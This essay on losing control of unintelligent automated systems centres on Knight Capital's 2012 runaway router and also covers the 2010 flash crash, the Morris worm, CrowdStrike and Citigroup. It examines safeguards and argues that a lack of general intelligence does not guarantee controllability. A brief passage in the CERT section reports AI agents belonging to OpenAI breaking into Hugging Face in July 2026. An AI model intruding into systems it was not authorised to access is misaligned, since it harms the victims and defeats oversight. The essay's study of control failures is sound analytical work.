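Automated selling had contributed to a much larger fall on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost 22.6 per cent in one day. Many large investors were using *portfolio insurance*, a strategy of selling index futures as prices fell, guided by computer models. Their sales lowered prices further, which triggered more sales. The 2010 algorithm instead sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price, and its own sales added to that volume. The 1987 crash also unfolded over hours, with people carrying out many of the trades, and share prices took about two years to recover.

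According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the 2010 crash looked like an isolated event for a while. Then on 15 October 2014, the prices of US government bonds, one of the most heavily traded investments in the world, shot up and fell back within about 12 minutes without any clear cause. Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that such episodes might be part of a "new normal". In 2016, the pound lost about 9 per cent against the dollar within minutes during early trading in Asia, then quickly regained much of the loss.

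Cryptocurrency markets have a more direct form of the 1987 loop. Many traders borrow to increase their bets, and an exchange's program sells a trader's holdings once they no longer safely cover the loan. The forced sale lowers the price, which can trigger the sale of another borrower's holdings. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and prices dropped. Within a day, exchanges had closed positions worth about $19 billion, the largest such total the data company CoinGlass had recorded.

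Unlike the 2010 crash, this crash had an obvious trigger in the news, but the connections between markets failed in a similar way. USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while still trading close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's program valued borrowers' collateral at Binance's own prices, so it sold the holdings of people whose tokens still had nearly their full value in other markets.

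## Knight Capital and a program with no working stop

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 involved a single program running on the firm's own computers. Knight had the right to switch it off at any moment, whereas the trading programs in the flash crash belonged to many firms, none of which could have halted the market alone. Knight still took about 45 minutes to stop its program, and the trades made in that time cost the firm more than $460 million.

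The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US regulator for share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### How old code came back into use

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received customers' orders from Knight's other systems and sent them to the exchanges. It could split a customer's "parent" order into several smaller "child" orders. If a customer wanted 500 shares, for example, SMARS might send child orders for 100 shares each, and it had to stop after five of them had been filled.

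SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which used a counter to track how many shares it had traded. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight wanted the counter for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the router's sequence of instructions. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, but Knight didn't discover this because it didn't retest the code.

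Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a trading programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's *flag*, a yes-or-no marker that tells the router how to treat an order. Once Knight had deleted the old code, a "yes" would send the order to the new code.

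Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. The technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. A "yes" now activated the new function on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

None of these decisions would have done much harm alone. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the eighth server would have had no old function to run. If the counter had still been in place, Power Peg would have started by mistake but stopped at the right number of shares.

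### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders for each parent order in rapid succession without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders, for which SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares. On average, each small customer order led to about 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares traded. SMARS averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second over 45 minutes, with about 100 shares in each trade.

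Customers had wanted to buy some stocks and sell others, so the errors went in both directions. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It was also *short* about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

Knight's own orders moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before, rose above $14. Knight then had to reverse its trades at worse prices. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) attributed the losses to Knight having to sell overvalued shares back into the market. The $460 million loss was about 7 per cent of Knight's $6.65 billion in positions, in line with the price changes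 that the SEC reported.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Knight did not lose the money at a steady rate, since the total depended on the prices at which it closed its positions, but the average gives a rough idea of what each minute's delay cost.

### The warnings that nobody used

Knight had its first warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend and then mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning. The desk's program quoted prices based on that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that program and added an item to a checklist but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

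Knight also reviewed its safeguards regularly, as an existing rule required. But the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced the penalty, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said that firms need to ask this about every component of every system.

Knight had almost an hour and a half's notice of the failure. At about 8:01 that morning, one of its internal systems began sending e-mails about some customers' orders for pre-market trading. The e-mails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of employees.

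Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The word "disabled" may also have sounded like good news. But Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, so anyone who knew that should have wondered why a current order involved it. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the failure by routinely monitoring these messages.

Once trading began, the unwanted shares piled up in an account that Knight used partly to hold trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Even if they had grown at a hundredth of that rate at first, they would have passed it within a minute and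 a half.

Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening of the market. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed trades only after they had happened and raised no automatic alarms. It did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. When trading was heavy, PMON lagged and its figures became inaccurate.

Exchange officials also noticed quickly and phoned Knight at about 9:35 to ask about unusual swings in dozens of stocks, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). If the loss had built up evenly, nearly nine-tenths of it would have come after that call. Unlike Wiener's operator, who learns too late that he should turn the machine off, people at Knight learned within minutes that something was badly wrong, but they did not know which of their systems was causing it. The account that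 held the unwanted shares gave them little help because it received positions from several sources.

### The repair that spread the fault

Knight had no written plan for an incident like this and relied mainly on its technology staff, who tried to find the fault while SMARS went on trading. The trouble had begun on the first morning the new code was in use, so the staff naturally suspected that code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

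Those servers then went back to treating a "yes" as an instruction to run Power Peg, so new orders arriving there set off the same flood of trades as on the eighth server. If customers' orders were spread evenly, the fault affected one order in eight before the repair and all of them afterwards. The SEC's order does not give the time of the repair, so nobody can work out from it how much of the loss the repair caused.

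Removing the recent change failed because the staff had the wrong explanation for the fault, though it is normally a sensible response. George Michaels, a former technologist at two large investment banks who was outside the firm, came closer to the cause. WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* reports his guess that the program was failing to register completed trades and so kept going after it should have stopped. He compared it to Disney's *Fantasia*, which retells the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice that Wiener had used.

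The staff could have stopped the losses without understanding the fault by disconnecting Knight from the exchanges. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that a firm in this position can typically use a kill switch. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader quoted in The Reformed Broker's *No Off Switch*, said he would have been surprised if the faulty trading had continued for even a minute or two, because "on these time scales, that is an eternity".

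Stopping may have been difficult partly because of how much business it could have interrupted. SMARS accounted for about 1 per cent of US share trading, and Knight as a whole for about 10 per cent. Shutting down SMARS alone would have stopped a small part of the business, but anyone who didn't know it was at fault would have had to cut off nearly everything, including customers whose orders were going through normally. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system and had none.

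Knight also could not undo most of the trades. IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market* reports that the exchange cancelled trades in only six of some 148 stocks. But when a software error at Goldman Sachs later sent mistaken options orders, the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, according to the SEC. Whether a firm can undo such a mistake therefore depends partly on the exchanges' rules and on how far prices have moved.

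### What intelligence or a limit would have changed

A human trader asked to buy 500 shares would notice something wrong long before reaching 1.9 million, even if nobody had told him to check. A router with general intelligence might also have stopped by itself, so in that respect Power Peg's lack of intelligence made the failure worse.

But a simple control could have done the same job. The SEC suggested one that compares the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. For each customer order, it would need to add up the shares sent out and block any above the number requested. This is the same arithmetic as the missing counter, done by a separate piece of code where orders leave SMARS.

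Knight lost control of Power Peg because the program traded faster than the staff could work out what was happening, even though it did nothing to prevent people from stopping it. It didn't hide like the Morris worm, and it had no copies on other people's machines that could bring it back. It had no aims and could not find a way round any obstacle, so it fits the comfortable view's description of an unintelligent machine.

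An automatic limit on the size of the firm's unwanted positions would have worked even if nobody understood the fault. Suppose that the positions grew steadily to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, and that Knight lost 7 per cent of whatever it had accumulated when trading stopped:

| Automatic limit | Time until trading stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
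| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | Just under 7 minutes | $70 million |
| None (as happened) | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These loss estimates are probably too high, because smaller positions would have moved prices less. A slower start would have delayed the stop but not increased the loss, since the loss depends on the size of the position. The limit would have had to block orders before they left the firm and count orders still waiting to trade. A limit that relied on PMON's delayed figures would have acted late.

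A $2 million limit might have been too strict to enforce automatically, because an account that collects trades from many sources could exceed it on an ordinary busy day. But Knight didn't need to choose the figure carefully, since even a $100 million limit would have kept the loss to about the size of the previous October's.

Knight could have built a control for SMARS cheaply. Other firms had kill switches, and Knight itself had an automatic shutdown for some of another trading group's strategies, which halted trading when losses passed a limit. This is good evidence that Knight was simply a badly run firm, as someone who believes that unintelligent machines are controllable could argue. But Knight still had to build the control, and the simplicity of the program did not make up for its absence.

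### The rescue, the takeover and the penalty

Knight first put its loss at $440 million. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, gives a final trading loss of $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with legal and professional costs. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million.

The first estimate of the loss was more than the $365 million in cash that Knight held at the end of June, and about one and a half times its revenue in the previous three months. Knight's share price fell 32 per cent on the day of the failure and another 63 per cent the next day, so the firm lost about three-quarters of its market value in two days. In its *Form 10-Q* (2012), a quarterly report filed that month, Knight Capital Group acknowledged "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business.

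On 6 August six investors, including the rival trading firm Getco, put $400 million into Knight in return for preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or roughly 73 per cent of the company. They paid the equivalent of $1.50 per ordinary share, compared with a closing price of $2.58 the day after the failure. The rescue therefore kept Knight in business largely at the expense of its existing shareholders. According to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*, two large brokerages soon resumed sending it orders.

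Knight also stated in its quarterly report that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their capital requirements at all times, but the SEC referred in its order to "significant net capital problems". Both statements may be true, because a firm can come close to the minimum without falling below it.

In December Knight agreed to merge with Getco, and on 1 July 2013 the two firms combined into a new company, KCG Holdings. That October the SEC fined Knight $12 million, about as much as the program had lost every 70 seconds on average. The SEC also required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, limited its trading and responded to incidents.

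## What control requires and what was built after the failures

Knight's staff were free to switch off SMARS at any moment, but for most of 45 minutes they did not know that SMARS was the system to switch off. Control means being able to predict, notice, stop and undo what a system does, and the four main failures broke it in different places:

| Case | Predict | Notice | Stop | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
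| Morris worm, 1988 | Morris misjudged how fast copies would pile up | Morris and the administrators noticed within hours | Morris had no means; administrators needed about two days | Mostly easy, since users' files were intact |
| NotPetya, 2017 | The attackers could not know which networks it would reach | Maersk noticed once its systems were failing | Maersk disconnected its network too late | The attackers had kept no keys; Maersk needed nearly two months |
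| Flash crash, 2010 | No firm foresaw how the programs would interact | Traders saw the fall at once but could not explain it | An automatic pause may have ended the fall | Prices recovered within minutes; exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Knight did not know that its old code could still run | Staff saw the unwanted shares but not their source | Knight needed 45 minutes, though it owned the program | The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks |

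Stopping a system doesn't always require knowing what is wrong with it. Nobody understood the flash crash while it was happening, yet the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini at the bottom of its fall. They could do this because the rule for pausing depended only on the size of the next price move.

Administrators could delete a copy of the Morris worm in seconds, but another would arrive from a neighbouring machine. The American computer scientist Fred Cohen had described this problem four years earlier in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He wrote that a virus can reinfect a cleaned program while the system is running, so removal is likely to fail unless people suspend some services or clean faster than the virus spreads.

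### Whether simple programs are predictable

Cohen proved that there is no general method for determining whether a program is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs with copies of itself. Experts therefore have no general method for predicting what a program will do from its rules, even when the program cannot learn and follows the same rules every time.

Suppose that someone has written a detector $D$, which examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. Cohen described a program $CV$, the "contradictory virus", that runs $D$ on $CV$ itself. If $D$ answers that $CV$ is a virus, $CV$ infects nothing. If $D$ answers that $CV$ is harmless, $CV$ infects other programs. In short,

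$$CV \text{ spreads} \iff D(CV) = \text{harmless}$$

and $D$ is wrong whichever answer it gives. The same trick works against any detector, so no detector can be right about every program. Apart from its call to the detector, $CV$ needs only a few lines and learns nothing, so a program's lack of intelligence is no guarantee that anyone can predict it.

But the proof shows only that every detector gets some program wrong, which leaves open how many. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Cohen pointed out that a scheme built for one known virus can catch it, for example by looking for a line of text that every copy contains. The virus's author can then change that line. In theory, there are also self-modifying viruses that no program can detect without sometimes flagging a harmless one. But defenders can accept some false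 alarms in exchange for catching more viruses.

The theorem also concerns programs that someone may have designed to defeat analysis. Neither Morris nor Knight had that problem, because they had their own code and could have tested it. New copies of Morris's worm kept attacking the machine they had come from, so a trial on a few isolated computers would probably have shown the copies accumulating. The SEC found that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter, and that a simple double-check in 2012 could have revealed the server the technician had missed.

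These two faults were predictable in the sense that ordinary testing could have found them. The flash crash was harder to predict because testing each trading program alone would have found little wrong, and testing them all together would have required a realistic copy of the market, including rival firms' secret programs.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In 1984, five years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will produce accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

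Perrow looked for two properties in a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, small faults in different parts can combine in ways that nobody designed and that operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that operators have no room to intervene. If a system has only complex interactions, operators may have time to work out what went wrong, and if it has only tight coupling, they may understand the failure and have prepared for it. When a system has both, they face a failure they don't understand and have no time to work out. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

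The flash crash fits this description well. An ordinary selling rule combined with ordinary reselling by high-frequency traders, and individual firms' sensible precautions removed buyers from the market. The steep part of the fall took only a few minutes. Perrow's theory also supports the five-second pause, because the pause added a little slack to a system that had none.

Knight fits Perrow's theory less well. Perrow claims that even excellent management could not prevent such accidents, but Knight's management was poor. A second technician or a working limit would probably have prevented the loss, so Knight is evidence for better checks rather than for the inevitability of such accidents. The theory does fit in some respects. Knight's system was fast, several small mistakes had to combine before anything went wrong, and removing the new code from seven healthy servers was a reasonable response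 that backfired because people did not understand the system.

Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because after almost any accident an investigator can find several contributing causes and call the system complex and tightly coupled. The theory is most useful before an accident, as a way to look for places where a system lacks slack and for safeguards that might interfere with one another.

### CERT's slow start

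The response to the Morris worm had depended on specialists who happened to know one another. Officials and researchers who reviewed it on 8 November 1988 recommended a permanent crisis centre. According to Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, an intruder broke into a computer on the US military network three weeks later, and the network's managers cut its link to the research network. Two days of rumour followed, partly because the managers tried to pass the disconnection off as a test. The Defense Department's research agency founded the recommended centre, CERT, only after this incident.

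The Foundation for American Innovation reports that CERT began with four part-time workers, some of whom had no background in security. It was responsible for emergencies on only two of the networks that made up the internet. Other countries and networks had to build their own teams, and these teams had to learn to trust one another before they would share information. Much of the world still had no such team when the Melissa virus struck in 1999.

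Spafford was disappointed with the results after 15 years. He wrote that CERT published some warnings weeks or months after they had appeared on public mailing lists, and that it had played little visible part in fighting several recent worms. He also thought a single centre was the wrong model, because many people working in different places had defeated the 1988 worm.

Such a centre can mainly help people notice an attack and share a fix. This would have been valuable against the Morris worm but could not have contained a worm as fast as Slammer.

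Finding out who is responsible can still be slow. In July 2026, AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was behind it. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which revealed this only later.

### Price bands and market-wide pauses

American markets already had safeguards on the day of the flash crash. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days later by CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, lists several. No single E-mini order could exceed 2,000 contracts, and the exchange rejected orders priced more than 12 points beyond the market. But the investor's algorithm sold 75,000 contracts in smaller pieces, so the cap on order size did not limit the total.

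Other safeguards failed because they covered only part of the market. The New York Stock Exchange switched Accenture's shares to a slower form of trading at 2:46 p.m. CME Group says orders then went to other exchanges, which possibly had fewer buyers and did not follow the same rule. Within minutes the shares had traded at one cent. CME Group was defending its own market and blamed the share exchanges, but this part of its account is consistent with the price movements.

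Another rule would have halted the entire market if the Dow fell by 10 per cent. The Dow was down about 9 per cent at its lowest, so the halt was never triggered.

Regulators and exchanges addressed these gaps over the next two years. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the circuit breakers for individual shares that began as a trial in June 2010, and the *price bands* that the SEC approved in May 2012 to replace them. A price band blocks any trade too far from a share's recent price, so it would have prevented the one-cent trades that exchanges had to cancel afterwards.

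The SEC also approved lower thresholds for the market-wide pause. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day, as JD Supra's *Refresher on U.S. Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The S&P 500 replaced the Dow as the benchmark partly because the change made it easier to halt shares and futures together, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020).

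The price bands worked poorly on the morning of 24 August 2015, when worries about the Chinese economy set off a worldwide sell-off. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the E-mini had dropped to its 5 per cent limit before the New York markets opened and could not trade any lower. Traders therefore could not use it to judge how much further shares might fall.

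The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, whose prices arbitrageurs normally keep close to the value of the shares the funds hold. The New York Stock Exchange's safeguards against a sudden sell-off delayed the opening of many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the shares the funds held were not trading at the open. Nobody could then tell what the funds were worth, and their prices plunged. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that this triggered 1,278 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products.

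Delayed openings explain only part of what happened, because a fund tracking Nasdaq-listed companies also swung violently. But one safeguard had deprived traders of the prices they needed, and another then kept interrupting trading while they tried to work without those prices. This fits Perrow's theory much better than Knight's failure did. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made matters worse by responding at different times and in different ways. A year later, they were trying to agree on common procedures.

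The market-wide pause worked better. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study from the exchanges' international trade body, found that on average returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. The study also tested for a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt for fear of being locked in, and found that they tended to hold back instead.

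*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is less favourable about trading just after reopening, when prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But it also found more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest, and it concludes that the pauses helped overall. This similar conclusion from a less favourable study matters because exchanges have an interest in praising their own safeguard. A pause covers every American stock exchange, so nobody can observe how the same market would have behaved without one.

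A trading pause closes the gap in speed that worried Wiener by making the machines wait for people. When a person has to take part in the decision, there is no other way to close it. The pause works because the exchanges can stop all share trading at once. Nobody could stop the whole internet in 1988, and no common rule paused the cryptocurrency exchanges during the forced sales of October 2025.

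### The market access rule and Citigroup's mistaken order

In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. It required automatic controls to block mistaken orders and keep each firm's total exposure within preset limits. The firm had to review the controls every year, and its chief executive had to certify them.

Most of the rule applied to Knight from July 2011 and the rest from the end of November, eight months before SMARS ran out of control. It required the kind of limit that would have stopped the program. Knight's compliance staff had examined the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But their written description of those controls left out important parts of the business, including, until July 2012, the trading desk that had lost $7.5 million in October 2011.

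In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied, and he did not notice the difference. One of Knight's controls kept order prices within 9.5 per cent of the best available price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 of the orders that set off Power Peg.

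A decade later Citigroup's London business had many more working limits than Knight, and they prevented most of the damage from a much larger mistake. On 2 May 2022 a trader there wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created an order for $444 billion, more than 7,600 times too large. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's financial conduct regulator, traces what happened to it:

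| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order the trader created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Blocked before reaching the selling algorithm | $255 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm, to sell over the rest of the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended by further limits while the algorithm was running | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The sales took 14 minutes and cost Citigroup $48 million. An index of continental European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. Limits had stopped or suspended all but about $26 billion of the order. Most of the remainder went unsold because the algorithm sold slowly enough for someone to intervene. This spare time is slack in Perrow's sense, and the 2010 selling algorithm had much less of it.

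Human approval did not prevent the failure. A window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could override most of the warnings without scrolling down. A second window gave the remaining total of about $196 billion and asked for confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK".

The people monitoring the trades also failed to catch the mistake in time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the firm's financial soundness, found that one team was on leave and that its replacements did not react to 284 alerts. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order. As with Knight's 97 unread e-mails, the alerts went to people whose job or software did not prompt them to act.

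Citigroup had tested each system separately, but not how an order passed from one to the next. A smaller accident in May 2018 had already exposed this weakness. An exchange rejected a pair of matching orders, one to buy and one to sell the same shares, because they were too large. To get round the limit, staff split up the purchase and sent part of it again, but they did not notice until after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million.

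### Updates that carry the fault

Automatic security updates address the slow patching that left many machines open to Code Red and Slammer, because they install without waiting for an administrator. But whoever controls the updates can change many computers at once, as NotPetya's attackers did through the updates of an accounting program.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike did similar harm without an attacker. Its software watches customers' computers for intrusions. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes two ways the company updated this software. CrowdStrike tested new versions at length and released them in stages, starting with its own machines. It released updates describing new attacks to look for more quickly, after another program, the Content Validator, had checked them.

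On 19 July one of these updates used 21 inputs, but the software's interpreter received only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a "confluence" of issues. The Content Validator expected 21 inputs, so it approved the update. The interpreter didn't check whether it was reading past the end of its list, and CrowdStrike had never tested a case in which the 21st input had to match something specific.

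Like Morris's and Knight's faults, this one would have shown up in the right test. CrowdStrike had tests and an automatic check, but both relied on the same mistaken assumption about the number of inputs, so they missed a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

Crashed computers could not download a correction, so the system that had quickly spread the faulty update was of limited use in repairing the damage. About 99 per cent of the affected software was running again by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The company now sends these updates to successive groups of machines and gives customers more control over when they receive them, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub*.

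Releasing an update in stages gives defenders time to see whether it does harm, and would probably have confined the crash to the first group. But the later groups wait longer for protection, and a worm as fast as Slammer would finish spreading before the second group received the update.

### Whether learning from failures counts as control

Someone could read this history as a success. Engineers found the cause of each failure and built something to prevent another like it. Large worms released by individual hackers became rare after 2005, the market-wide pause worked in March 2020, and Citigroup's limits stopped or suspended about 94 per cent of an enormous mistaken order. The famous cases are a biased sample, because hardly anyone writes about the mistaken orders that limits block every day. The Foundation for American Innovation goes further, arguing that accidents like the Morris worm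 are a gift when people can understand them, because they prompt institutions to prepare for worse ones.

Much of Perrow's theory is right, but it doesn't rule out making accidents rarer or less damaging. He thought society might have to redesign or abandon its most dangerous systems. For trading programs and office networks, it has been reasonable to accept some accidents and improve the safeguards.

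The lessons learned have often been narrow, however, as Knight's were after its loss in October 2011. Spafford noted in 2003 that all three kinds of weakness the Morris worm had used (misplaced trust between computers, unchecked input and careless default settings) were still common. He expected to be making the same complaint in 2013 or 2018. The decline of mass worms suggests he was too pessimistic, but NotPetya spread in 2017 through trusted updates, an unpatched flaw and stolen passwords.

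Learning from a failure afterwards is also different from controlling a system while it is running. A repair gives people more control over the next failure of the same kind if somebody installs it wherever it is needed. Citigroup's New York desk had used a limit on the total value of a basket since 2013. That limit would have blocked the whole $444 billion order, but in 2022 the London desk still didn't have one.

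## The argument from these cases, premise by premise

People who cite failures like Knight's or the Morris worm against the comfortable view are making a short argument:

1. These programs had no general intelligence.
2. They did serious harm.
3. The people responsible could not control them at the time.
4. So a system's lack of general intelligence does not guarantee that people can control it.

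### One counterexample against a universal claim

The conclusion denies that people can control every machine without general intelligence. Let $G(x)$ mean that machine $x$ has general intelligence, and $C(x)$ that the people responsible can control it. The comfortable view is then

$$\forall x\,(\neg G(x) \rightarrow C(x))$$

and a single machine that has neither intelligence nor anyone in control of it refutes the view:

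$$\exists x\,(\neg G(x) \wedge \neg C(x))$$

The argument would still work if three of the four main cases turned out to be bad examples. It doesn't need premise 2 either, since a harmless program that nobody could stop would refute the comfortable view just as well. The harm matters because people usually offer that view as a reason not to worry.

A counterexample is very little evidence of how often control fails. Unintelligent machines could still be controllable nearly all the time, and intelligent machines could still be much harder to control, since none of the four cases involves one. Someone who held the comfortable view as a rule of thumb can therefore keep it. But a firm that has only a rule of thumb, rather than a guarantee, still needs a limit on its trading program.

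Premise 3 would be too easy to satisfy if a failure of any one part of control were enough. Nobody can undo a sent letter, but we don't usually say that the sender has lost control of the post. A stricter standard would require that the people responsible could not stop the program before it had done most of its harm. The Morris, Maersk and Knight cases all meet this standard. The flash crash is doubtful, because an automatic pause may have ended the fall, and the investor could perhaps have cancelled its sale if it had tried.

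### The further step to catastrophe

Some people draw the stronger conclusion that unintelligent systems could cause a catastrophe. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that the real danger was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He also warned that people depend so heavily on the internet that a crash could cause enough panic to destroy society in a few days.

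Getting from loss of control to catastrophe takes at least three more premises:

- An unintelligent program can reach something that a whole society depends on.
- The harm keeps growing to that scale, and does not stop earlier because the program runs out of targets or people find a defence.
- People cannot repair the damage or find substitutes quickly enough.

None of these premises follows from the original argument, and each needs its own evidence about networks, supplies or recovery. Maersk's employees took orders over WhatsApp while their systems were down, which counts somewhat against the last premise, at least for one company. Dennett's example mainly supports that premise, since in his story the harm comes from people panicking when a machine stops. It doesn't show that a runaway program could bring the internet down.

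### Whether the programs borrowed their authors' intelligence

A critic of premise 1 can argue that the worms were intelligent because they carried their programmers' intelligence. Morris knew how an overlong request could take over the finger program, and the worm applied his knowledge to one machine after another. On this view, the administrators were up against a clever student acting through his program.

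Dennett (2009) replies in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, starting from a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory accurately and was wrong only to find it absurd. He credits Alan Turing with a similar discovery about computing. Before Turing, computers were people, many with degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that a machine could do their calculations perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

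Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. It gets more food as a result, but it doesn't need to know why it does this.

In the same paper, Dennett gives a better comparison for a worm than the cuckoo chick, whose behaviour nobody designed. The larva of the caddis fly makes a sieve to catch food in running water, and the sieve is designed much like a lobster trap. Neither the larva nor anyone else has the reasons for the sieve's design in mind. But the people who make lobster traps mostly understand why they work, and one of them explained it in a patent application. A worm is like the lobster trap in this respect, so the critic is right about where its cleverness came from.

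But a trap doesn't understand anything just because its maker did, and the maker's understanding is no help once the trap is on the seabed with the wrong animal in it. To judge control, we should therefore ask whether any person chose the program's next step after its release. A burglar who breaks into computers by hand passes this test, because he can try something else when a method fails. The Morris worm attacked the University of Pennsylvania's machines 210 times without trying anything new. Nobody picked out the hospitals in Pennsylvania that NotPetya hit, and nobody at Knight decided to turn an ordinary customer order into 1.9 million shares of trading.

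Whether a system adapts can depend on the period one looks at. Code Red's second version corrected a mistake in the first. If we count the worm and its author as one system, that system adapted between the two versions but not while the corrected worm was spreading.

The intelligence a program relied on did not always come from the people who released it. NotPetya's attackers used an exploit developed by the National Security Agency without having to discover the flaw themselves, and the agency's experts had no say in how the attackers used it.

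The objection would also make every designed machine intelligent, even a thermostat, because it counts the maker's intelligence as the machine's. The comfortable view would then apply to nothing. If the maker's intelligence doesn't count, premise 1 is true of the worms and of Knight's router.

Dennett would reject a sharp line between machines that comprehend and machines that don't. He argues that as a machine's competence grows, it becomes less convincing to insist that it has no comprehension at all. This makes premise 1 a matter of degree, but a worm that repeats the same failed attack for 12 hours shows very little comprehension.

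The objection weakens the flash crash example more. Thousands of human traders were making decisions as the market fell on 6 May 2010, and nobody outside the firms knows what all the algorithms could do. The sell algorithm was unintelligent, but the system that crashed included both programs and people. Knight or a worm is a clearer example of premise 1.

### Whether floods make the point trivial

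Floods and landslides kill people and have no intelligence, which refutes the claim that harm requires intelligence. A critic may therefore think that premise 2 is already well known. But the comfortable view is about machines that people build and run. Unlike landslides, these machines follow instructions that people wrote, which is why people are supposed to control them.

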